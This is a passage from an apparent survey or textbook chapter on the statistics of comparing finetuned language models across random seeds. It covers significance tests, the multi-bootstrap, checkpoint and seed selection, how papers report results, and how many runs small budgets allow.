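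### Tests that suit run scores

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods scatter equally. It divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

The further $t$ is from zero, the less likely it is that seeds alone produced the difference. The significance threshold depends on the number of runs and is a little above 2 for 20 restarts of each method. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends this test because it gave fewer false positives than the alternatives at similar power.

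Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested reinitializing BERT's top layers before finetuning. Over 20 seeds on RTE, ordinary finetuning averaged 69.5 ± 2.5 and reinitializing averaged 72.6 ± 1.6. The standard error of the difference is 0.66 points, so $t = 4.7$, and a 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.7 to 4.5 points. The same calculation gives $p \approx 0.01$ for STS-B, 0.09 for MRPC and 0.11 for CoLA. Even with 20 restarts, seeds alone could plausibly explain the gains on MRPC and CoLA.

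If the methods are equal on all four tasks, testing each task at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which makes it 1.25% here. The RTE gain is easily significant at this level, and the STS-B gain is borderline. The stricter level also raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 15.7 to 22.3.

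Rank tests use only the order of the scores. The Mann–Whitney test pairs every restart of one method with every restart of the other and counts how often each wins. One very low score can't dominate the result, which is useful when scores are irregular, but the test treats a failed run at 53 much like an ordinary run at 68. It also can't produce a small p-value with very few restarts. Three scores from each method can be interleaved in 20 ways, so even if all three of one method's runs beat all three of the other's, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

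The bootstrap recalculates the difference in means on many random resamples of the runs, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough runs to represent that distribution. With five restarts of each method, the interval is about a quarter narrower than the t-test's. By a rough calculation, it will exclude zero for two identical methods about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

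None of these tests handles failures well on its own, so it helps to compare the failure counts separately. In the mixout experiments on CoLA, 7 of 20 default runs failed and 1 of 20 mixout runs did. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives $p = 0.04$. Most papers run too few restarts to detect smaller differences in reliability. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one would take more than 400 restarts of each method.

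### Almost stochastic order

The mean, the median and the best score sometimes rank two methods differently. Ulmer and colleagues repeat an example with thousands of runs of a network that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The Adam optimizer gave a higher mean accuracy than the RMSprop optimizer (92.2 against 91.9), but RMSprop gave a higher median (93.5 against 93.2) and the best single run.

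Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, proposed a test for such cases that compares the whole distributions. Method A is *stochastically larger* than method B if, for every score, A has at least as high a chance as B of exceeding it. Equivalently, A's worst tenth of runs ends at a higher score than B's worst tenth, A's median is higher than B's, and so on all the way up. Real methods rarely meet this condition completely, so the test measures how badly they violate it. Let $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ be the scores that a share $t$ of each method's runs fall below. The violation ratio is

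$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{A(t)<B(t)} (A(t)-B(t))^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 (A(t)-B(t))^2\,dt}.$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0 if A leads everywhere, 1 if B does, and 0.5 if their leads balance. The test uses the bootstrap to find an upper limit for $\varepsilon$, and A counts as better if that limit is below a chosen threshold. Ulmer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.2.

Of the two invented methods from an earlier section, A had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1, and B had a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 3. A's scores are higher up to the 69th percentile and B's are higher above it, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.17$. With enough restarts, the test would favour A, but B had the higher best score in 96% of comparisons with 20 restarts each. Almost stochastic order takes account of the whole distribution, but it doesn't show which method is better for someone who keeps the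 best of several runs.

Ulmer and colleagues simulated scores from four distributions, including one with two peaks, and compared almost stochastic order with five other tests. When both sets of scores came from the same distribution, the other tests gave false positives about 5% of the time. Almost stochastic order had the same rate or a lower one, and its rate fell as the number of runs grew, but it missed more real differences. They recommend it for scores with an unusual or unknown distribution, and a standard test when the distribution is known. For restarts that rarely fail, Welch's test is simpler and needs fewer runs.

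### Seeds and test examples are separate sources of error

All the tests so far treat the evaluation examples as fixed. They can show that a method would win again with new seeds on the same examples, but not that it would win on new ones. For $n$ restarts of each method and $m$ shared examples, the variance of the difference in means is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

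Here $\tau$ describes how much the gap between the methods varies across examples. More restarts shrink the first term but don't change the second.

Suppose $\tau$ is 30 percentage points, because the new method helps a lot on some examples and hurts on others. On RTE's 277 dev examples, the second term alone gives a standard error of 1.8 points. No number of restarts could then confirm a 2-point gain for RTE-like text in general. Zhang and colleagues tested on half of those examples, so their 3.1-point gain would have a standard error of about 2.6 points instead of 0.66 and would need confirmation on more data.

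Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed the multi-bootstrap to handle both sources at once. They had pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds, at about four and a half days per run, because nearly all BERT research rested on a single pretrained model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of seeds at random from those available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a set of test examples in the same way.
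3. Calculate the difference between the methods on the chosen seeds and examples.
4. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and look at the spread of the differences.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the supposedly better method loses. Each repetition uses the same drawn examples for both methods. If each run of one method has a counterpart in the other that started from the same pretrained model, both methods also use the same drawn seeds, which removes the variation that the paired runs share. Otherwise, the procedure draws seeds for each method separately.

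Sellam and colleagues applied the test to a measure of gender bias, the correlation between a model's gender assumptions about 60 occupations and the real share of women in them. They trained BERT on extra text with the gendered pronouns swapped. A short period of this training after ordinary pretraining lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and the paired version of the test gave $p = 0.001$. Using the swapped text throughout pretraining lowered the correlation further, from 0.256 to 0.192, but whether this second reduction is statistically significant depends on what the test includes.

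| Sources of variation in the test | p-value |
|---|---|
| 25 seeds only | 0.005 |
| 60 occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The result would have looked like a clear success in a test over seeds alone. If the errors are roughly normal, these p-values imply that the choice of occupations contributed more than twice as much variance as the choice of seeds. Seeds can matter more on other tasks, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found with 1,000 questions and very few runs.

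The same procedure works for restarts that all begin from one pretrained model, but the conclusion then applies only to that model. This can be a serious limit, since the correlation in the bias experiment ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds.

### Evidence from repeated experiments

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two systems for finding names in news text, one by Ma and Hovy and the other by Lample and colleagues. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21 and concluded that their system significantly improved on the other system's 90.94.

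| System | Published | Seeds in rerun | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The reruns reverse the ranking. If the means differ by as much as the medians, comparing one run of each system would pick the wrong one about 28% of the time, and 25 restarts of each would have been enough to detect the difference reliably. Seeds may not fully explain the reversal, because Ma and Hovy's published score is higher than the scores of all 86 reruns. A difference in software or settings probably contributed.

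Reimers and Gurevych used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found that the two distributions differed. As Colas and colleagues point out, that test can't show which of two methods is better. The evidence for the reversal is that the medians and quartiles were all higher for the Lample system.

To see whether this was a special case, Reimers and Gurevych trained 1,830 network configurations on five labelling tasks, using two seeds for each configuration. On the name-finding task, the scores from the two seeds differed by a median of 0.38 points, more than the published gap between the two systems. The largest difference on any task was 8.2 points. These networks had no pretrained layers, but the published gaps were just as small in much of the BERT literature.

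In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs on five tasks, including BERT on RTE and SST-2. Redrawing which examples went into the training and test sets caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Changing the data order and repeating the hyperparameter tuning each caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

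This limits what restarts can tell us. If all $k$ runs share the same data split and the same tuned settings, their scores have something in common, and the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation that the shared choices create. The second term doesn't disappear as $k$ grows. On RTE, 100 runs that varied only the starting weights estimated performance about as precisely as two runs that varied everything, including the tuning. Varying everything except the tuning did much better and cost no more per run. Bouthillier and colleagues put the price of 100 complete repetitions at 1,070 hours of computing, against 21 hours when they tuned only once.

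They also simulated how often common ways of comparing methods go wrong. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain of about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement, missed about 90%. The threshold caused this high miss rate, not the use of means, because it stays at two standard deviations however many runs are averaged. A t-test's threshold falls as runs are added.

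They propose estimating the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. They call A better if the evidence rules out a probability of 50% and is compatible with one above 75%. This test missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a false positive rate of about 5%. If scores are normal with equal standard deviations, a 75% chance that A beats B corresponds to a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with 95% power takes 29 runs of each method, according to a standard formula for rank tests.

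Bouthillier and colleagues also advise giving both methods the same seeds and data splits and comparing them pair by pair. Sharing the split helps because both methods get the same easy and hard examples, but using the same finetuning seed probably helps little. In the two-seed experiment of Dodge and colleagues, scores varied almost as much across runs of the same method with the same starting weights as across unrelated runs.

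### How papers use and report seeds

In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing papers, for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". The first 100 results contained 85 relevant papers from 2015 to 2021.

| Use of seeds | Papers |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 24 |
| Comparing methods over several seeds | 24 |
| Combining models into an ensemble | 13 |
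| Choosing the best model | 12 |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 |

Bethard counts the top two rows, 48 of the 85 papers, as risky and found no clear improvement over the years. But comparing scores over several seeds is appropriate for two fully specified recipes, as an earlier section argued. The 24 papers with one fixed seed are the clearer problem. The true share of single-seed papers is probably higher, because the search missed papers that never mention seeds, and many of those will have used only one. The counts are approximate because Bethard was the only person classifying the papers and gave each a single category.

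In 2019, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the mean or spread of their scores, and 10% gave the number of hyperparameter settings they had tried. Only 24% reported dev scores alongside their test results.

Dodge and colleagues responded with a checklist of what papers should report: the dev score corresponding to each test score, the number of trials, the method of choosing between them, and either the expected best score for each budget or another measure of the mean and spread. They based it on a reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to complete in 2019. Their survey covers papers from the year before, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the requirement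 worked.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) write in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that checklists at machine-learning conferences ask authors to describe their training in enough detail for others to repeat it. That detail doesn't tell readers what results to expect if they do. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 finetuned language models on Hugging Face: the 100 most downloaded and 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. In the random group, 65% of the models with any documentation listed the training hyperparameters and 56% gave the seed, usually 42. Only three models in the whole sample came with results from more than one run, and none came with a failure rate. Two developers said they had released the best of three seeds but gave only that run's score.

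These describe released models, so it is reasonable for them to report the score of the released run. They are still a poor guide for anyone who plans to repeat the training. The survey suggests that detailed recipes have become common much faster than repeated runs.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods should get the same number of restarts and the same tuning effort. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, however, the budget may be the reason. Even equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison, because researchers often know from experience which settings suit an older method.

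Researchers should not use the same data to choose a run or setting and to report its score. When test labels are hidden, they can split the dev set in half, as Zhang and colleagues did, and Du and Nguyen after them.

Researchers should also fix the number of restarts before they see the results. If they run five restarts, test the difference at the 5% level, and add five more each time it falls short of significance, for up to five tests, they will find a significant difference between identical methods about 14% of the time.

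Publishing every run's score lets readers calculate whichever summary they need, including the expected best score for the number of runs they can do themselves. Publishing each run's answers to each test example is even better, because the multi-bootstrap requires them, and the files are small compared with the models.

The count of restarts should include failed runs, even those the researcher stopped early or threw away. A mean alone isn't enough to describe the results. Choi and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect false answers to questions. Most runs scored about 97%, but roughly one in five scored well below that, several no better than guessing. The mean was between the two groups, at a score that almost no run had.

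One proposal is a "recipe card" that states the lowest acceptable score, the number of runs, how many runs scored below it, and an upper limit on the failure rate. After five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring that limit below 5%.

### A model results table

The invented results below compare a new training method with ordinary finetuning on a task with 1,000 test examples. Each method was tried with 12 hyperparameter settings, then given 30 restarts with the chosen setting. A failed run scores 53. Values after ± are standard deviations over restarts.

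| | Ordinary finetuning | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts started and finished | 30 | 30 |
| Failed runs | 0 | 3 |
| Upper limit on failure rate (95%) | 10% | 24% |
| Mean test score, all runs | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 70.1 ± 6.1 |
| Median test score, all runs | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Mean test score, successful runs | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 2.0 |
| Expected best of five, dev score | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Expected test score of the run chosen from five | 70.5 | 72.4 |

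A second table gives the differences with their uncertainty.

| New method minus ordinary | Difference | 95% interval, seeds only | 95% interval, seeds and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.1 | −2.3 to 2.5 | −2.7 to 2.9 |
| Successful runs | 2.0 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 3.9 |

The new method's successful runs are 2 points better, but one run in ten failed, so the means over all runs are practically equal. The large standard deviation of 6.1 suggests a problem like this, and the row of failed runs confirms it.

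Someone who can train five models and keep the best should prefer the new method. The run they choose will score about 72.4 on new examples, compared with 70.5 for ordinary finetuning. The 74.2 in the row above is too high an estimate because it includes the chosen run's luck on the dev set. A company that trains one model per customer without checking it should probably stay with ordinary finetuning, since a gain of 2 points doesn't justify giving one customer in ten a useless model.

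The difference of three failures against none could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$), and ordinary finetuning could itself fail up to 10% of the time. The evidence for the 2-point gain is slightly stronger. The gain is clear when only the seeds vary, but the interval that also covers the choice of test examples almost reaches zero. More restarts would help to settle the failure rates, but estimating the gain more precisely requires more test examples.

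## What can be concluded when a large model is finetuned only a few times?

A few runs can show that one training method beats another if the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs. They can also support claims about the particular models they produce. But they can't establish a gain of a point or two unless scores barely differ between restarts, and two or three runs are too few to measure that difference reliably. Testing one finished model many times doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

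### How current papers report results

Finetuning a large model takes a lot of compute. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model to write programs. One run took 256 graphics processors about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours. Comparing two methods on this model with 29 restarts each, the number needed to detect a 2-point difference on RTE, would take about 650,000 processor-hours.

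Most papers therefore base their main results on one run, and some add a few repeats in an appendix. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, reports results from seed 42 in its main table and later adds two more seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains a 35B model to carry out machine-learning projects, also started with seed 42 and added two more. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports single runs for six models on six tasks, and three runs for a small part of those model-task pairs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) reports a second seed for only its three most important configurations.

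Other papers put means in their main tables. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) averages over two seeds, and *DAGent* (2026), which trains an 8B model to research questions online, averages over three. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrained their method and two competitors with five seeds each, but only for their 3B model.

These papers are probably more careful than average, since they all discuss seeds, and repeated runs were very rare in Choi and colleagues' survey of released models.

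### Choosing a checkpoint or a run

A model's score can rise and fall during RL, so the reported score depends on which checkpoint is used. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested its models every five updates and used the highest-scoring checkpoint from the first training run. The paper states this rule, but according to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), most papers on this kind of RL don't state how they chose a checkpoint.

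That paper also found that using the best checkpoint for each benchmark, instead of one from a fixed point in training, raised the baselines by 1.98 points on average and its own methods by 1.71. The comparison stayed fair because both gained. A paper that did this only for its own method could gain about 1.7 points over the baseline without having a better method. For comparison, Jang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.1 points.

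A fair rule for choosing a checkpoint uses separate validation data and treats every method alike. In *AIPO* (2026), each method trains for 200 updates, and the checkpoint that scores best on held-out validation data is used for the final test. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) also applies one rule to all methods, and notes that a baseline that gets worse late in training can still be judged on an earlier checkpoint. This is fair to the baseline, but the final score then doesn't show the deterioration, much as a best-of-restarts score doesn't show failed runs.

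Validation scores don't always identify the best checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint after training on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward gave the best result in none of the 12 comparisons, and choosing the last checkpoint gave the best result in two.

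Developers may also select a checkpoint between stages of training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion weights. Its developers start RL from the supervised checkpoint most likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Anyone reproducing the recipe would also need to repeat that search.

Choosing among seeds has a similar effect. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method, Cue-GRPO, with GRPO, a standard RL method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The paper's main experiment used seed 42. The table shows the percentage of competition problems solved with one attempt and with 256 attempts.

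| Seed | Cue-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts | GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

Of the three seeds, 42 is the most favourable to Cue-GRPO, both with one attempt and with 256. With one attempt, Cue-GRPO leads by 1 point with seed 42 but not with either of the other seeds. With 256 attempts, it leads with all three, by 3.4 points on average. Nothing suggests that anyone picked seed 42 for its result, since it is a common default and one of the three had to be the most favourable. But if the paper had reported only that seed, readers would have seen the same numbers as if someone had picked the best of three.

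The choice between the mean and the best score hardly matters when the gain is large. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images, the first of three seeds had the highest accuracy, only 0.4 points above the mean. The method beat a competitor by 17.6 points on one group of puzzles.

### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

The seeds discussed so far are training seeds, which in RL also determine the answers the model samples to learn from. An evaluation seed fixes the random choices a finished model makes when it answers test questions. If a researcher trains $k$ models and evaluates each one $m$ times on the same questions, the variance of the overall mean is

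$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{km}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between training runs and 5 points between evaluations. Evaluating one model 60 times gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and more evaluations cannot bring it below 2. Evaluating three models 20 times each also takes 60 evaluations but gives a standard error of 1.3 points.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied the second kind of seed by evaluating nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. One set, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. The upper figures are probably ranges, since a model answering 30 questions independently can't have a standard deviation above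 about 9 points. They recommend at least ten evaluations on sets this small.

They then re-evaluated many published models under the same conditions, using ten seeds for AIME. The models below were all trained with RL, starting from R1-Distill, a 1.5B reasoning model. AIME'25 is the 2025 set of 30 problems.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
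| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they re-evaluated the models. They concluded that only DeepScaleR was clearly better across benchmarks. RL worked better on models that hadn't already learned to reason from another model's answers, and the gains from supervised finetuning held up well. One supervised model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5 on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

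Their verdict on RL may be slightly too harsh. One of their figures compares the gains with the spread of single evaluations of R1-Distill. This suits a paper that evaluated its model once, but a mean of ten evaluations is much more precise. They count STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, yet a t-test on the numbers in the table gives $p \approx 0.02$ for its AIME'24 gain and 0.002 for FastCuRL's. These tests treat the 30 problems as fixed, and the smaller gains on AIME'25 are a good reason for caution.

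Each row also comes from a single finished model. The results are good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model beats R1-Distill, but they don't show how often the DeepScaleR recipe would produce a model that good.

The same noise can inflate a checkpoint's score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and someone evaluates each once on AIME'24, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average, given a standard deviation of 4.8. With 16 answers per question, the excess falls to about 2 points, which could still be mistaken for a real gain.

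A ± sign can describe variation between training seeds or between evaluation seeds. Jang and colleagues give standard deviations over five evaluations of a single trained model, and report their three training runs only in an appendix. *ArgGYM* (2026) makes clear that its three scores of 53.7, 54.0 and 52.2 come from one checkpoint and don't measure variation between training runs. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) measures both kinds of variation, with three training seeds and three evaluations of each model.

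A large test set can also make results from a few training runs look more convincing than they are. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* pools 21,342 answers from two training seeds and finds that its method improves accuracy ($p = 0.00027$). That test treats each answer as independent evidence, but each method was trained only twice. Tested separately, the two seeds give $p = 0.0007$ and $p = 0.09$. The paper acknowledges that two seeds are too few to describe a distribution.

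*What Broke & Why* suggests that one seed is enough when the variation within a run is small. Its example is a system that speeds up text generation by guessing several words ahead. A single run gives many measurements of how many guesses are accepted. These describe that trained system well but can't show that another training run would behave the same way. The guide does, however, reject a 2-point RL gain based on one seed.

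### How much do training runs differ?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the strongest evidence that single runs of large models can mislead. They used LoRA, which saves resources by freezing the pretrained weights and training small added matrices. After spending several weeks comparing data and recipes for their 35B model that reasons in Greek, they repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three scores spanned 7.7 points, more than any effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The model always gave its most likely answer in the tests, so evaluation seeds can't explain the difference.

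Most other recent measurements are much smaller.

| Work | Model and training | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35B, supervised, LoRA | 3 | 4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 8B and 14B, supervised, LoRA | 3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, RL for programming | 3 | at most about 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B, RL for programming | 3 | about 0.7–1.0 |
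| *MLToolBench* | 35B, RL for machine-learning projects | 3 | 1.0 |
| *DAGent* | 8B, RL for online research | 3 | below 1.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B, RL for answering questions by search | 5 | 0.8 |

So neither LoRA nor a large model always gives unstable results. The Greek model's poor logic score in one run accounts for most of the 7.7 points, if the three parts of the test count equally. Ma and colleagues also found that the variation depended on the test, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the average of seven benchmarks but 2.6 on one with only 125 questions.

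Many RL experiments also repeat only the last stage of training. In each of *MLToolBench*, *WinDOM* and Zheng's experiments, all runs start from the same supervised model, so the spread between runs leaves out variation from the supervised stage. This may be one reason the RL figures are small.

Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. That is 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek model, and 0.3 to 3.1 for an estimate of 0.5, as in Zheng's experiments. The low estimates are more convincing together, because several groups found them with different models and tasks. But these groups could still have missed occasional bad runs. If one run in ten goes badly, three runs will include no bad ones 73% of the time.

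Summary figures can easily obscure such failures. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* finetuned RoBERTa-large, which is small by current standards, with five seeds per task. It calls its measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. The standard deviation for the harder of its two RTE results was 18.2 points, not the 4.3 given in an earlier section. Two of the five runs probably failed, because the published mean of 69.6 and standard deviation of 18.2 would match three runs scoring about 84.5 and two scoring 47.3, the result of always choosing the less common label. With a standard deviation of 18.2, the estimate of 287 restarts per method for a 1-point difference would rise to about 5,200.

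The study also found that two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even though accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Overall accuracy doesn't always show differences between runs of larger models either. In Zheng's 32B experiments, the overall pass rate was stable, but with one training setup the share of hard problems on which programs crashed or gave wrong answers had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

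By contrast, the Greek model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, although its accuracy varied. The number of runs a researcher needs therefore depends on which behaviour the claim is about.

### What a small budget allows

Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise repeating the baseline before testing any changes. They had built five more training datasets before discovering how much the seed mattered. They had also selected about 15,600 examples for reasoning quality, but training on a random selection of the same size lowered the score by only 0.5 points. A few early repeats would probably have shown them that such small differences meant little.

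Repeating the baseline can still give false reassurance. If one run in three goes badly, as they suspect, three baseline runs have only a two-in-three chance of including both good and bad results. The baseline's spread may also differ from the new method's. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a 7B model for RL, with three RL runs each. One averaged 69.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other averaged 67.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A researcher who repeated only the steadier method would underestimate the uncertainty. The 2.1-point gap is large compared with 0.2, but Welch's test, which uses both standard deviations, gives $p \approx 0.08$.

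The common rule of thumb of believing only effects larger than the baseline's spread is too lenient after three runs. If a new method is no different from the baseline and scores are normally distributed, a single run of the new method will differ from the baseline's mean by more than the range of the three baseline runs about 24% of the time. The table shows the gap needed to keep false alarms at 5%, assuming both methods vary equally.

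| Runs of baseline and new method | Gap needed, in estimated standard deviations | If the estimate is 0.5 | If the estimate is 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 points | 22 points |
| 3 and 3 | 2.3 | 1.1 points | 10 points |

The same rule is too strict when there are many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one recipe effect of 6.9 points across 15 separately trained models, with $p = 0.0008$. The effect was smaller than their 7.7-point range but much better supported than a difference between two single runs. They estimated that a direct comparison would need about 11 seeds per method to have a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect, and 40 for a 3.2-point effect.

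Smaller models allow more restarts with the same compute. In Zheng's experiments, a 7B run took about 600 processor-hours, less than a tenth of the time for a 32B run. The 7B runs varied somewhat more, so their spread was a cautious estimate of the larger model's. But smaller models don't always vary more, since BERT-base was more stable than BERT-large.

Smaller models are less reliable for predicting which method will score higher on a large model. Ma and colleagues compared two earlier methods, Thinker and AutoRefine, with five seeds at 3B. Thinker averaged 42.9 and AutoRefine 40.4, a clear difference given standard deviations below 1 point. But at 7B, the published scores were 45.2 for Thinker and 45.5 for AutoRefine. Running more seeds at 3B would only have made the researchers more certain of a result that didn't hold at 7B. It is better to use small models to discard weak ideas and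 estimate the spread in scores, then repeat the final comparison at full size.

The last piece of advice is to claim only large differences, but how large depends on the spread between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, over three seeds on six mathematics benchmarks. VEPO gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points at 1.5B, and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 at 7B. The standard deviations between seeds were between 0.4 and 0.6, so even a test that ignores the pairing of seeds supports a gain at both sizes. Three runs are enough to claim a 2-point gain here, but would be far too few if scores varied as much as the Greek model's.

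*DAGent* reports that none of its three seeds reversed the ranking of its method over GRPO. A method identical to GRPO would have a one in eight chance of beating it with all three seeds, so the size of the gaps matters as well as their direction.

When scores vary a lot between restarts, a few runs can't rule out an effect either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) found that a method called CARE gained 4 to 6 points over three seeds when a 7B model trained on its own answers. With GRPO as the training algorithm and five seeds, the gain dropped to about zero, but the 95% interval ran from −9.4 to +6.8 points, so a gain of the original size was still possible. The change of algorithm could also explain the drop. The experiment gives no good reason to add CARE to GRPO, but it doesn't show that CARE has no effect.

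Some effects are large enough that even one run is fairly convincing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's base model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions, while every finetuned model they tested did so on more than 97%. Variation between seeds could not plausibly explain that change, but it could easily explain a small change in the same models' accuracy.
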